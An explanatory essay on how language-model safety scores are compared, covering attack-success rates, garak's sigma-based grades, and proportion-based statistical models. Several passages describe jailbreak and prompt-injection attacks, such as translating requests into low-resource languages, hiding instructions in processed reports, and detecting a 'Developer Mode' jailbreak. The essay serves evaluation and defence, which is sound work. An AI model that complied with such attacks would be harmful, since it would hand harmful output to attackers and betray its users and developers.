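# Distributional assumptions when safety scores are compared across a few dozen models

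## Attack-success rates, reference sets and sigma flags

Developers and outside researchers test a language model's safety partly by sending it adversarial prompts, which are requests written to draw out behaviour that the developer wants the model to refuse. The attack-success rate (ASR) is the share of attempts that make the model do what the test counts as a failure. The pass rate is one minus the ASR, so a higher pass rate indicates a safer model. For example, a model with an ASR of 5% has a pass rate of 0.95.

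A pass rate of 0.95 is hard to interpret by itself, because the attacks may have been weak. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a statistical guide from the AI company Anthropic, says that a test score is mainly meaningful relative to other models' scores. Some testers therefore keep a reference set, a group of models that have already taken the same test, and grade each new model (the candidate) by its distance from the group's average. They measure that distance in standard deviations, written with the Greek letter sigma, which reflect how widely the group's scores spread. A sigma flag is a grade or pass/fail verdict that depends on whether the candidate's distance crosses a set number of standard deviations. garak, an open-source scanner for weaknesses in language models, grades this way.

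Standard deviations suit quantities such as adult height, which cluster around an average and thin out evenly on both sides. Pass rates fall between 0 and 1 and often cluster near the top, and a reference set may hold only a few dozen models, so a sigma flag may mean something different here.

### How one score arises

The tester starts with a list of requests, perhaps disguised or rewritten using an attack method. The model answers each request one or more times. Repetition matters because language models choose their words partly at random, so a model that refuses a request once may comply the next time. A judge then labels each answer as a success or failure for the attacker. The judge can be a person but is usually software, either a program that searches for refusal phrases or a second language model with written instructions. The tester then uses the labels to calculate the attack-success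 rate, which is a proportion.

The attack-success rate depends on how testers count repeated attempts. If each request gets one answer, the share of successful attempts and the share of successful requests are equal. If each request gets several, many testers count the request as a success for the attacker when any answer passes the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) shows that if every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. A 1% chance per attempt becomes about a 60% chance of at least one success over 90 attempts, though the model is no weaker on any single attempt.

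### Why rates from different papers cannot share a reference set

Published ASRs measure different things, which is a problem for a tester who wants to save money by collecting them into a large reference set instead of testing models. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) treats an ASR as an estimate of an underlying probability, which depends on the kind of request, the conditions of the attack and the definition of success. It sets two conditions for comparing ASRs: the underlying probabilities must be worth comparing, and each ASR must measure its own probability accurately.

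Chouldechova and colleagues' leading example concerns the number of attempts. Huang and colleagues had reported an 89% success rate for their own attack on one Llama 2 model and 31% for a rival method, but the higher figure came from picking the best of 392 answers to each request and the lower one from a single answer. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries. Chouldechova and colleagues then gave a smaller Llama 2 model a different set of unaltered requests, 50 times each, at a setting that makes its answers highly random. They got an attack-success rate of 83% without using any attack method.

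Prompts differ too, and some do not belong in a safety test. The same team examined the ten requests about political activities in a published set of 160 supposedly harmful requests. Answering one of the ten would clearly break the usage policy in question, seven were borderline, and two were harmless. A model that answers the two harmless requests gets a worse safety score.

The judge can affect ASR even more than the prompts do. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight attacks on three models with the same 50 requests. One attack translated the requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic. Its ASR was 96.0% when the judge only checked that refusal phrases were absent, and 2.7% when a language model assessed whether the answer was of any use. The team read one model's final answers and found that 31 of the 50 merely translated the request back into English, an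 unhelpful answer that contains no refusal phrases.

The ASR for the same attack on the same model can vary widely with the test settings, and papers tend to publish the result from the setting with the highest ASR. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, ran one well-known attack on one model and got ASRs from 71% to 85% by varying details such as the chat format and the numerical precision of the model's weights. Leaving out the system message, the standing instructions that precede a conversation, lowered the ASR to 47%. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested one attack family on one model in 36 settings and found ASRs from 0% to 81%, with a mean of about 16%.

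The standard deviation of a reference set pooled from such figures would reflect differences between laboratories' methods as well as differences between models, and the two could not be separated afterwards. A usable set needs every model to be tested with the same prompts, the same number of attempts and the same judge, which largely explains why reference sets stay small.

Even under a common protocol, a judge's errors can give equally safe models different ASRs. Chouldechova and colleagues give the case of two models that both truly fail half the time, with a judge that classifies 80% of each model's answers correctly. Suppose the judge catches 76% of the first model's failures and wrongly marks 16% of its safe answers as failures, while for the second model those figures are 90% and 30%. The first model's measured ASR then averages 46% and the second's 60%, a gap due entirely to the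 judge.

### The mean, the standard deviation and the bell curve

Suppose that one team has avoided these problems and tested ten models on the same 100 prompts, with one answer to each. The pass rates below are invented:

1.00, 1.00, 1.00, 0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.20

A candidate model then takes the test and scores 0.60.

The mean, or ordinary average, of the ten reference scores is 8.69 / 10 = 0.869. For the standard deviation, take each score's distance from the mean, square it, add up the squares (0.572), divide by nine and take the square root. The result is about 0.252. Dividing by nine instead of ten is the usual correction when a small sample stands in for a larger population. The candidate's Z-score is its distance from the mean in these units:

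Z = (0.60 − 0.869) / 0.252 ≈ −1.07

Judging how unusual the candidate is from its Z-score requires a further assumption, usually that the scores follow a normal distribution. This is the symmetrical bell curve, in which the mean equals the median (the middle value) and values become rarer at a known rate with distance from the mean. In a normal distribution 68.3% of values lie within one standard deviation of the mean, so by symmetry 15.9% fall below −1. Only 2.3% fall below −2. A tester who relies on these percentages and flags everything below −2 expects to catch roughly the worst one in 44 models. The candidate, at −1.07, would be flagged at a threshold of −1 but not at −2. On the same assumption about 14% of models would score below it, which makes it mediocre but not alarming.

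The ten scores do not look much like a bell curve. They are skewed, meaning that one tail is much longer than the other, and the two lowest scores pull the mean well below the median of 0.975. They also show a ceiling effect, because three models have the best possible score and this test cannot separate them, although a harder one might. Real scores can also be bimodal, with two clumps and few values in between, as might happen if some developers train their models hard against attacks and others do little. Ten scores are too few to tell whether 0.70 and 0.20 are outliers or the edge of a second clump.

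### Two kinds of variation

The figure of 0.252 measures how much the models differ from one another. The standard error is the usual measure of how far a single model's score would move if the team ran the test again with fresh prompts and fresh answers. People often confuse the two, in medicine as much as in machine learning. *On Using Standard Deviation or Standard Error of the Mean* (Habibzadeh, 2025) gives the example of 36 people whose blood sugar has a mean of 106 mg/dL and a standard deviation of 30 mg/dL, which measures how much the people differ. The standard error of the mean is 30 / √36 = 5 mg/dL, which measures how precisely the survey has estimated the average. Measuring more people would shrink the standard error but leave the standard deviation roughly the same.

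For a pass rate p from n independent prompts with one answer each, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). The candidate's is √(0.6 × 0.4/100), or about 0.049, which gives a wide 95% interval for its underlying pass rate, from roughly 0.50 to 0.70. Beyer and colleagues put common attack datasets at 100 to 500 prompts and cite studies that used as few as 40. With 40 prompts, the candidate's standard error would be 0.077. Errors this large often make it impossible to separate closely ranked models. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such calculations, re-analyses one public leaderboard and finds that a third of the gaps between neighbouring models were not statistically significant.

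Sampling error comes from both the choice of test prompts and the randomness in the model's answers. Running each prompt several times and averaging the results reduces only the error from the answers. In Miller's example, where the prompts range evenly from impossible to trivial, two answers per prompt cut the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. His formula for the standard error also assumes that the prompts are unrelated. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for related questions raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points. Attack prompts that share a template are probably related in much the same way.

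Whether to include chance variation in the choice of prompts as a source of error depends on the question being asked. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of work at the US standards institute, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Two models can differ clearly on the fixed set while the evidence about the wider universe remains inconclusive. Every model in a reference set is tested on the same prompts, so an unlucky draw of hard ones tends to lower all the scores together. Comparisons within the set are therefore somewhat more precise than the separate standard errors suggest.

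In the invented set, sampling error is a minor matter. If the ten models differed only by luck of this kind, their scores would spread by about 0.024 on average, a tenth of the actual 0.252. Nearly all of the spread is real difference between models. The choice of yardstick therefore changes the candidate's result enormously:

| What the 0.269 shortfall is divided by | Size | Result |
|---|---|---|
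| Spread of the ten reference models | 0.252 | −1.07 |
| Standard error of their mean | 0.080 | −3.4 |
| Standard error of the candidate's own score | 0.049 | −5.5 |

A sigma flag uses only the Z-score in the top row. The bottom row shows that the candidate's underlying pass rate is almost certainly below the average of 0.869, but models differ so much that the candidate is still only about one standard deviation below it.

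The same problem arises when inspectors compare hospitals. *Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* compares 41 hospitals on the proportion of their patients with a bad outcome. Several hospitals stand out when the limits allow only for sampling error. When the limits also allow for extra variation between hospitals, one stands out as worse than expected and one as better. However, wider limits can hide real differences. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, a study of Dutch intensive care units, warns that units inside the limits may still differ systematically, although their differences are usually attributed to chance. A language model without a sigma flag may likewise be much less safe than the models it is compared with.

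### Is the candidate ordinary?

The candidate failed 40 attacks out of 100, where a typical model in the reference set failed two or three, and its Z-score is −1.07. There are four broad ways to grade it. Defenders of standard deviations accept the −1.07 as a simple measure that adjusts for how hard each test is. Others would fit a statistical model built for proportions, which uses the count of 60 passes in 100 and accounts for the limits at 0 and 1. Testers who prefer ranks and robust statistics use the candidate's rank or its distance from the median, so that one disastrous model cannot inflate the scale of comparison. Some would replace the group average with a fixed limit on how many attacks may succeed, or with a ratio to the failure rate of one chosen reference system. The choice depends on how real scores are distributed across models, how that distribution affects a flag, and how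 much can be concluded from a few dozen models when many of them are close relatives.

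## The case for standard deviations: how garak grades a model

The candidate's 60 passes out of 100 could mean a weak model or strong attacks. Defenders of standard deviations distinguish the two by comparing the candidate with other models on the same test. The reference mean shows how hard the test was, and the standard deviation shows how much models usually differ on it. A Z-score corrects for both.

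Real tests differ enough for the correction to matter. In May 2025 garak published reference figures for many attacks. In one, the attacker hides instructions in a report that the model has to process, and the reference models had a mean pass rate of 0.41 with a standard deviation of 0.26. In another, the attacker tries to make the model output raw control codes that can interfere with a user's terminal, and the mean was 0.83 with a standard deviation of 0.09. A model that scores 0.65 on both has a Z-score of +0.93 on the first and −2.05 on the second. Only the second result points to a weakness that most other models do not share, so a developer with limited time would probably want to start there.

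The method also takes little work to reuse. Once somebody has tested the reference models, anyone else can grade a new model against them using only a mean and a standard deviation for each test. Some faults in the test also partly cancel out. If an automatic judge is too strict, it lowers both the candidate's pass rate and the reference mean, so the gap between them changes less than either score does. This works only when the judge's errors affect every model about equally, and Chouldechova and colleagues' example of two equally safe models with different measured rates shows that they may not.

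A bell curve matters only for turning Z-scores into percentages of models, not for calculating them. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation keeps the models in the same order and the gaps between them in proportion, so a tester can use Z-scores to decide what to look at first without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

Another reason to compare models with each other, rather than use a fixed pass mark, is that it is hard to say in advance what pass rate a model should reach on each of dozens of attacks. *garak* (Derczynski, Galinkin and colleagues, 2024), the paper that introduced the scanner, argues that a security weakness in one setting may be no problem in another, and that models and attacks both change constantly. The performance of other current models at least provides a default.

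### From the bag to a Z-score

garak is a free tool that the chip company NVIDIA maintains. As of December 2026 it is at version 0.18.0 and has more than 190 probes, each of which sends a model prompts designed to bring out one kind of failure. Detectors then check the answers. Some search for telltale phrases such as "Developer Mode", which suggests that a well-known jailbreak has worked, and others are trained classifiers that recognise, for example, toxic language. Each combination of a probe and a detector produces one pass rate per model, and garak calculates a separate Z-score for each combination.

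The developers call their reference set the bag. garak's *Calibration* gives five criteria for choosing it:

- Quantity: enough models for usable results, but few enough that testing them all stays practical.
- Recency: recent models, because older ones can give uncompetitive results. Changing the bag too often, however, makes it hard to compare one scan with the next.
- Size: a mix of models with 1–10 billion, 11–99 billion and over 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).
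- Provider: no more than two models from any one provider.
- Openness: a preference for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they are the easiest to survey.

The provider rule probably improves the statistics most, because it stops one company's training habits from dominating the mean. The preference for open weights is for convenience, and its drawback is that anyone who scans a closed commercial model is comparing it mostly with open ones.

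The developers run every model in the bag through the same probes and detectors with the same settings, which gives garak's figures a large advantage over a reference set pooled from published papers. However, the bag's configuration sets three answers per prompt, while the default for an ordinary scan is five. This difference should do little harm, because the pass rate is the share of all answers that pass, and extra answers make it more precise without raising or lowering it.

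Such a share does not measure the risk from a persistent attacker, who needs only one success. garak's *Reporting* describes a separate figure for the chance that at least one of several attempts succeeds, but the Z-score still uses the share of all answers.

The results for the bag go into a calibration file, which lists the mean pass rate, the standard deviation and the p-value from a Shapiro-Wilk test for each probe-detector pair. The test checks whether a sample could plausibly have come from a normal distribution by sorting the scores and measuring how closely they match the pattern typical of a normal sample of the same size. The p-value is the probability that a sample from a truly normal population would fit at least as badly, so a very small p-value is evidence against normality. A large p-value is weaker evidence for normality, because the test can easily miss a departure from it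 in a small sample.

For the hidden-instructions attack above, the p-value is 0.45, which gives no reason to doubt the bell curve, but for many other pairs it is far below the usual cutoff of 0.05. Garak calculates the Z-score the same way whatever the p-value is, so users who want to know whether the percentages behind a grade are believable have to look up the p-value and judge for themselves. Still, the developers deserve some credit for publishing it, since it lets anyone check the assumption for each pair.

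The newest public calibration file appears to be from May 2025, which makes the reference models at least a year and a half old. Their age probably flatters newer models on many attacks, but newer models are not always more resistant. The introduction to garak compares an old GPT-3 variant with ChatGPT and finds the more recent model much more susceptible to attacks that disguise instructions in unusual encodings. Old reference models can therefore distort a grade in either direction. Testers who need a current comparison can make their own, using a script described in garak's *analyze* that calculates a new calibration from any set of scan reports.

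### The minimum standard deviation

Sometimes every model in the bag gets the same score. In the May 2025 file, all of them completely resisted one set of ready-made jailbreak prompts, according to one detector, so the mean was 1 and the standard deviation 0. Calculating a new model's Z-score would mean dividing by zero. Near-perfect agreement is almost as much of a problem, because with a standard deviation of 0.001, a model that failed one prompt in a hundred would score ten standard deviations below a perfect mean.

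garak avoids this by replacing very small standard deviations with a fixed minimum. The developers give two reasons. The minimum makes the calculation possible when the bag agrees perfectly, and it represents the uncertainty that comes from having tested only some of the world's language models. The second reason is a good one. If a few dozen models all score 1.00, it does not follow that every other model would, and the true spread is very likely larger than zero.

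But the grade then depends on the size of the minimum standard deviation. Suppose the bag has a mean pass rate of 1. With a minimum of 0.02, a model with a pass rate of 0.99 would get a Z-score of −0.5, and one with 0.95 would get −2.5. With a minimum of 0.05, the same two models would get −0.2 and −1. For such tests the Z-score no longer depends on how much the reference models differ, so a grade cutoff becomes a fixed limit on the failure rate, expressed in units that look like standard deviations.

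### Five grades

garak's report gives both the pass rate and the Z-score a grade from 1 (worst) to 5 (best), in imitation of DEFCON, the US military's scale of alert levels. The absolute grade depends on the pass rate and the relative grade on the Z-score. For the relative grade, garak's developers assume that the middle 10% of models are average, the bottom 15% terrible and the top 15% great.

These percentages are where the bell curve comes in. The developers put the middle 10% between −0.125 and +0.125, and they describe scores below −1 as much worse than average and scores above +1 as much better. In a normal distribution 9.9% of values do fall within 0.125 standard deviations of the mean, and the 15.9% below −1 is close to the stated 15%. The figures suggest that the boundaries between the five grades are −1, −0.125, 0.125 and 1. If so, a normal population of models would divide as follows:

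| Relative grade | Z-score | Share of models |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | below −1 | 15.9% |
| 2 | −1 to −0.125 | 29.2% |
| 3 | −0.125 to 0.125 | 9.9% |
| 4 | 0.125 to 1 | 29.2% |
| 5 | above 1 | 15.9% |

How harsh this is depends on what counts as failing. In *reporting*, a proposal on the code-sharing site GitHub, Leon Derczynski (username leondz, 2025) counts grades 1 and 2 as fails. With the boundaries above, about 45% of models would then fail each relative grade if scores were normally distributed. A model would fail if it were only an eighth of a standard deviation below the mean, which is about three percentage points for the hidden-instructions attack. The developer would learn little more from a fail than that the model is in the lower half, though most people would take a sigma flag to mean that something about the model is unusual.

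About one ordinary model in six would get grade 1 on each test, which makes it a sensitive alarm. This matters because defenders can fairly answer that grade 1 is the real alarm, and that the five grades exist so that nobody has to rely on pass or fail. The HTML report makes the alarm more sensitive by giving each group of tests the lowest grade of any test in it. If a group contained ten unrelated tests, a typical model from a normal population would have an 82% chance of at least one grade 1, which would give the whole group a grade 1. Related tests tend to fail together, which lowers the figure, but a large group will often get the worst grade without containing a remarkable result.

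In the invented example, the candidate's Z-score is −1.07, so its relative grade is 1. The reference model that scored 0.70 gets a 2, and even a perfect score gets a 4. Grade 3 runs from about 0.84 to 0.90, a narrow range compared with the sampling error from 100 prompts. A model whose underlying pass rate equalled the reference mean would score outside that range in roughly three scans out of ten. Small differences between grades 2, 3 and 4 on a single test therefore deserve little attention.

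### Why the lower grade counts

If every reference model is weak against an attack, an equally weak candidate gets an average Z-score. The developers acknowledge this problem in their documentation and note that a model with a high pass rate can also get a low Z-score because the others did even better. garak therefore uses the lower of the absolute and relative grades. leondz argues that any other way of combining them would hide important failures.

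The rule protects against the blind spot well. Suppose the whole bag resists an attack only 2% of the time. A candidate that resists 4% of the time might earn a good relative grade, but its absolute grade would be very poor and would decide the result. However, the rule does not soften a poor relative grade. A candidate that resists 95% of the attempts gets a combined grade of 1 if the other models nearly always resist all of them. The best argument for that outcome is that the other developers have evidently closed this hole, so a model that still lets one attempt in twenty through has a known and fixable weakness. The Z-score does not measure whether that weakness matters.

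A probe added after the calibration run has no mean or standard deviation, so garak cannot calculate a Z-score for it. leondz's notes propose using the absolute grade alone in such cases, on the grounds that the combined grade is the lower of the absolute and Z-score grades anyway. But leaving out one grade can only raise the result or keep it the same, so models would tend to look slightly better on uncalibrated tests.

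### One number for a whole scan

A full scan produces a long list of grades, and users without a security background asked for something simpler. In January 2026 NVIDIA's developers merged leondz's proposal to have garak report a single overall score from 1.0 to 5.0. According to garak's *Tier-Based Score Aggregation*, the tool first takes the lower of the absolute and relative grades for each probe-detector pair. It then sorts the pairs by tier, a ranking of how much each probe matters, and ignores those below the second tier. It calculates the harmonic mean of the grades in each remaining tier, then averages the two results, giving the first tier twice the weight of the second, and rounds to one decimal place.

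The harmonic mean is the number of grades divided by the sum of their reciprocals, and it gives low grades extra weight. The developers chose it so that an uneven model would score lower than a consistent one with the same ordinary average. Suppose a model has first-tier grades of 5, 5, 5 and 1. Their ordinary average is 4, but their harmonic mean is 4 / (0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 1) = 2.5. Four grades of 4 have the same ordinary average and a harmonic mean of 4. If the first model's second-tier grades are 4, 4, 3 and 2, their harmonic mean is 3, and the model's overall score is (2 × 2.5 + 3) / 3, or 2.7.

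The same property makes the score easy to misread. If a model's Z-scores varied from test to test as the normal curve predicts, its relative grades would have a harmonic mean of about 2.3 over many tests, with the grade boundaries above. Absolute grades can only lower that. A score of 2.3 would then describe an ordinary model, but it looks close to a fail on a scale from 1 to 5, where most people would take 3 as average.

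Grades are also ranks, and averaging them treats the step from 1 to 2 as having a definite size. In the notes, leondz concedes something close to this by asking only for a number that need not measure true distances. leondz also concedes that every pair within a tier counts equally for lack of a better idea, and that grouping tests by technique and by impact would be better. The 2025 calibration run included 13 probes that disguise text, using methods from Morse code to Braille. A general weakness to disguised text could lower many grades, whereas an equally serious weakness that only one probe covers would lower one.

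The developers rejected a percentage because a score of 100% would suggest that a model is fully secure, which garak can never show. They warn that relying on their chosen score in place of the full report is always a security risk: "Do not do this, do not let other people do this." Scores are comparable only between scans with the same version and configuration of garak, and a checksum shows when two scans definitely do not match. Because new versions add tests, the same model will most likely score worse on later versions, as the developers intend.

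When a tester merges several reports, garak recalculates the Z-scores with the calibration data of the installed version. A reviewer of *fix* (Parkanzky, 2025), which changed the merging tool, noted this and accepted it on the understanding that users would merge reports with the version that produced them. If they use a different version, a model's grades may change even though its answers have not.

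TrustyAI, an open-source project that connects garak to a platform for building AI applications, already includes the number in a scan's overall results and describes it as more meaningful than a plain pass or fail. That is true in the limited sense that five grades carry more information than two. TrustyAI also supplies the number of attempts, the attack-success rate and a code that identifies the version and the probes. A careful reader could use these to heed some of garak's warnings, but a reader who sees only the number could not.

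### A stricter threshold with borrowed baselines

AdversaryPilot, an open-source tool that analyses garak's results, treats a model as a critical finding only when it is more than two standard deviations worse than a benchmark. It uses attack-success rates, so a positive Z-score means the model did worse than the benchmark. Scores between 1 and 2 are rated notable, and scores from −1 to 1 are rated normal. If scores followed a normal distribution, 2.3% of models would be rated critical, about a seventh as many as would get garak's grade 1.

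AdversaryPilot's documentation argues for difficulty adjustment on the grounds that raw attack-success rates are uninterpretable without context. In its example, a jailbreak succeeds 60% of the time against a model. If similar models have a mean of 55% and a standard deviation of 12 points, the Z-score is only 0.42, which is within the normal range. Knowing this, a security team avoids a false alarm over a rate that seems high.

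The example is equally an argument against the method, because the jailbreak still works on most attempts, yet the tool would call it critical only if the attack-success rate exceeded 79%. "False alarm" is the right description if the team wants to know whether its model is worse than others, but not if it wants to know whether the model is safe to deploy. garak's absolute grade is meant to catch such cases, so combining the two grades is the sounder design.

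AdversaryPilot's baselines are weaker too. They come from HarmBench and JailbreakBench, two published collections of attack tests, and the tool applies them by matching 27 of garak's probes to broader categories of attack. The prompts and judges behind the benchmark figures may differ from garak's, so the resulting Z-score may partly reflect the difference between two tests, a problem garak's developers avoid by running the whole bag themselves.

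The invented candidate's attack-success rate of 40% is 1.07 standard deviations above the ten reference models' mean of 13.1%. AdversaryPilot's rule would classify that as a notable finding, one step above normal, while garak would give the same model its worst grade.

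## The case for models built for proportions

garak and AdversaryPilot both measure a model's distance from its peers in raw percentage points. A tester can accept the comparison and still object to the scale. A normal curve with the invented reference set's mean of 0.869 and standard deviation of 0.252 puts 30% of models above a pass rate of 1.00, which is impossible. The curve also ignores how many prompts lie behind each score, although 6 passes in 10 are much weaker evidence than 600 in 1,000. Statistical models built for proportions start from the counts and keep every prediction between 0 and 1.

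### Log-odds

The simplest approach converts each pass rate to its logit, or log-odds, before calculating a mean. The logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of a pass, p/(1 − p), where p is the pass rate. A pass rate of 0.90, for example, has odds of 9 to 1 and a logit of 2.2. The logit is 0 at a pass rate of 0.50 and 4.6 at 0.99, and it has no upper or lower limit, which suits a normal curve. It also spreads out the scores crowded near the top of the range. Going from 0.90 to 0.99 counts for slightly more than going from 0.50 to 0.90, which is reasonable in a safety test because it cuts failures tenfold rather than fivefold.

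Log-odds are undefined for a perfect score, because the formula divides by zero, and for a score of 0, because zero has no logarithm. The usual correction adds one half to both the passes and the failures. A model with y passes on n prompts then gets ln((y + ½)/(n − y + ½)), which is 5.30 for 100 passes out of 100.

On this scale the ten reference models have a mean of 3.158 and a standard deviation of 2.164. The candidate, with 60 passes, has log-odds of 0.401, so:

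Z = (0.401 − 3.158) / 2.164 ≈ −1.27

| Pass rate | Z-score, raw scale | Log-odds | Z-score, log-odds scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | +0.52 | 5.30 | +0.99 |
| 0.97 | +0.40 | 3.33 | +0.08 |
| 0.90 | +0.12 | 2.15 | −0.46 |
| 0.70 | −0.67 | 0.84 | −1.07 |
| 0.60 (candidate) | −1.07 | 0.40 | −1.27 |
| 0.20 | −2.65 | −1.37 | −2.09 |

The candidate looks a little worse on the log-odds scale. If log-odds follow a normal distribution, about 10% of models would score below it, compared with 14% on the raw scale. Switching to log-odds makes a threshold of −1 stricter, raising the score below which models are flagged from 0.62 to 0.73, but it makes a threshold of −2 more lenient, lowering that score from 0.36 to 0.24.

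Adding one half is a convention, and the exact amount hardly matters here. Adding 0.1 instead gives the candidate a Z-score of −1.20, and adding 1 gives −1.29. The bigger weakness is at the top of the scale, where going from 99 passes to 100 raises a model's log-odds by 1.11, more than going from 60 to 80 does. One lucky answer can therefore look like a large difference in safety, and on a test where most models score close to 100, much of the standard deviation would come from luck.

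### Separating luck from real differences

The beta-binomial model accounts for luck directly by treating each score as the result of two steps. First, each language model's true pass rate comes from a beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1 and has a shape set by two parameters, α and β. The average true rate is α/(α + β), and a larger α + β means that the models' true rates are closer together. Second, the number of test items the language model passes follows a binomial distribution with that true rate, like the number of heads in repeated flips of a biased coin.

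The variance of the observed pass rates is then the sum of two parts:

variance of observed rates = average of p(1 − p)/n + variance of true rates

The first part is sampling error, and the second is real differences between models. In the invented set, the standard deviation is about 0.251 for the true rates, barely below the 0.252 for the observed rates.

The correction matters much more when the scores are close together. Suppose a group of models averages 0.98 on 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.02 across models. Luck alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.014, so it accounts for about half of the variance. A raw Z-score would treat all of the variance as differences between models.

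The beta distribution that best fits the ten invented scores has α of about 1.4 and β of about 0.23. It is concentrated near 1, with a long tail towards 0, and puts about 13% of true pass rates below 0.60. The normal curve puts 14% there, so the more realistic shape changes the estimate very little for this candidate.

The same fit gives an estimate of a new model's true pass rate that combines its own result with what is known about the group:

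estimated rate = (α + passes) / (α + β + prompts)

The estimate for the candidate's 60 passes in 100 is 0.604, almost exactly its raw score of 0.60. With 6 passes in 10, the estimate would be 0.64. Statisticians call this pull towards the group average "shrinkage". It is strongest for the noisiest scores, which are the most likely to be extreme by chance.

### What hospital inspectors learned

Hospital inspectors have to decide which of many proportions are unusual, and they have worked on this problem for much longer than testers of language models. *Statistical methods for healthcare regulation* (Spiegelhalter, Sherlaw-Johnson and colleagues, 2012) describes the methods that England's health regulator used to rate hospital trusts and choose which to inspect. One of the main tools is the funnel plot, which shows each trust's result against the amount of data behind it, with a horizontal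 line for the standard and control limits on either side. The limits narrow as the amount of data grows, because chance affects a large hospital's result less than a small one's. For proportions, the limits can be calculated from the binomial distribution itself, without assuming a bell curve.

In a funnel plot of changes in the rate of MRSA, a drug-resistant infection, 16 of 168 trusts fell outside the limits meant to contain 95% of them. About eight would fall outside by chance alone, so perhaps half of the 16 had done nothing unusual.

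A funnel plot of language models would need only one pair of limits, because every model is tested on the same number of prompts. But most models would fall outside those limits. With the standard at 0.869 and exact 99.8% limits for 100 prompts, eight of the ten invented reference models fall outside, six because they are too good and two because they are too bad. This excess variation is called overdispersion. Emergency readmission rates at English hospitals had the same problem. Most hospitals fell outside the 99.8% limits, and a regulator cannot sensibly call most hospitals abnormal.

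The usual remedy, used in the comparison of 41 hospitals, is to add the variance of the true rates to the sampling variance. *Methods for Comparing Clinical Outcomes across Institutions*, a British case study of this research, explains that the funnel then stops narrowing and its limits become nearly parallel. The candidate's adjusted score is −0.269/√(0.034² + 0.251²) = −1.06. The plain funnel plot had put the candidate about eight standard errors below the mean, but the adjusted score is almost identical to the original Z-score. When models differ this much and are tested on 100 prompts each, a tester gains little from the extra work.

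The adjustment also changes what a flag means. *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’* points out that widened limits identify units at the edge of the group, rather than testing whether a unit differs from the benchmark. A sigma flag for a language model likewise identifies a model at the edge of its group. The Dutch registry in that study also moves the most extreme results closer to the rest before it estimates the extra spread. Otherwise, the worst units would widen the limits and be harder to flag.

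The English regulator marked a trust as underachieving if it was one standard deviation worse than its own target and could do a lot to improve, but usually required two if the standard was the national average. These standard deviations measured chance variation, so they are not directly comparable with garak's. Still, the regulator demanded stronger evidence for comparisons with a group average, while garak makes the same kind of comparison and gives its worst grade at −1.

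Spiegelhalter and colleagues also give an example of what can go wrong without shrinkage. The government based each trust's infection targets on a single year. Taunton and Somerset NHS Trust had 37 cases in 2002–2003 and, apparently by luck, only 23 in the baseline year that followed. It had 40, 41 and 38 cases in the next three years and missed its target each time. Spiegelhalter and colleagues recommend averaging several years or, if there is only one, shrinking the baseline towards the average for all trusts. A developer that sets a safety target from one lucky test of its previous model could make the same mistake.

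### Models and prompts together

The beta-binomial model uses only the total number of passes, so it cannot distinguish a model that fails the same five prompts every time from one that occasionally fails any of them. A hierarchical logistic model uses every answer:

log-odds that model i passes prompt j = overall level + effect of model i + effect of prompt j

The model effects come from one normal distribution and the prompt effects from another, and the data determine the width of each. Statisticians call these random effects. The standard deviation of the model effects measures how much language models differ after accounting for sampling error and hard prompts, so a tester could use it in a Z-score. The estimated effects also shrink toward the average, especially for models with few answers.

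This family of methods goes by several names, including generalized linear mixed models. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, the full report behind NIST's summary, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied one of these methods to simulated data and to results from 22 frontier models on three benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They compared it with two simpler methods. One averages all the scores and divides their standard deviation by the square root of the number of questions. The other also uses averages but separates variation between questions from variation between repeated answers to the same question.

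For accuracy on the fixed set of questions, the simplest method gave intervals that were much too wide, because it counted the choice of questions as a source of error. For accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions, its intervals were valid but wider than the second method's. The mixed model's were the narrowest, with similar estimates of accuracy. The mixed model probably gains precision by using all 22 models' answers to estimate how hard each question is. It also requires more assumptions, and NIST claims the advantage only for a well-specified model.

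The mixed model also shows where the variation comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two reasoning tasks, word problems about small tables and judgments of logical arguments. On the table problems, they answered each question more consistently, but their accuracy varied more from question to question. In a safety test, a similar result would suggest that a few prompts reliably cause failures, which a developer could probably fix more easily than failures scattered across the test.

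Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (*Same Model, Different Weakness*, 2026) used a statistical model of this kind to study jailbreaks. They gave four language models 363 adversarial scenarios in English and Mexican Spanish, with and without images, and collected 52,272 ratings from 18 human judges. An attack counted as successful if a judge rated the answer harmful to any degree. The overall attack-success rates were 11.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 14.7% for GPT-5, 33.4% for Qwen Omni and 41.2% for Pixtral Large. The statistical model estimated the log-odds of success from the language model, the language, the type of attack and several other factors, with random effects for prompts and judges.

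The prompts' effects had a standard deviation of 1.74 on the log-odds scale, so a prompt one standard deviation above average multiplies the attacker's odds by 5.7. If an average prompt succeeds 10% of the time against some model, a prompt one standard deviation stronger succeeds 39% of the time, and one equally far below average succeeds 2% of the time. Ford and colleagues conclude that prompts explain more of the variation than the choice of language model does.

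The study also found that Pixtral Large was more vulnerable to attacks than Qwen Omni in English but less vulnerable in Spanish. In English, attacks succeeded 50.5% of the time against Pixtral Large and 31.2% against Qwen Omni. In Spanish, the rates were 32.0% for Pixtral Large and 35.6% for Qwen Omni. No rescaling of a single score could reveal this reversal. The statistical model could describe it because it allowed each language model's vulnerability to depend on the language.

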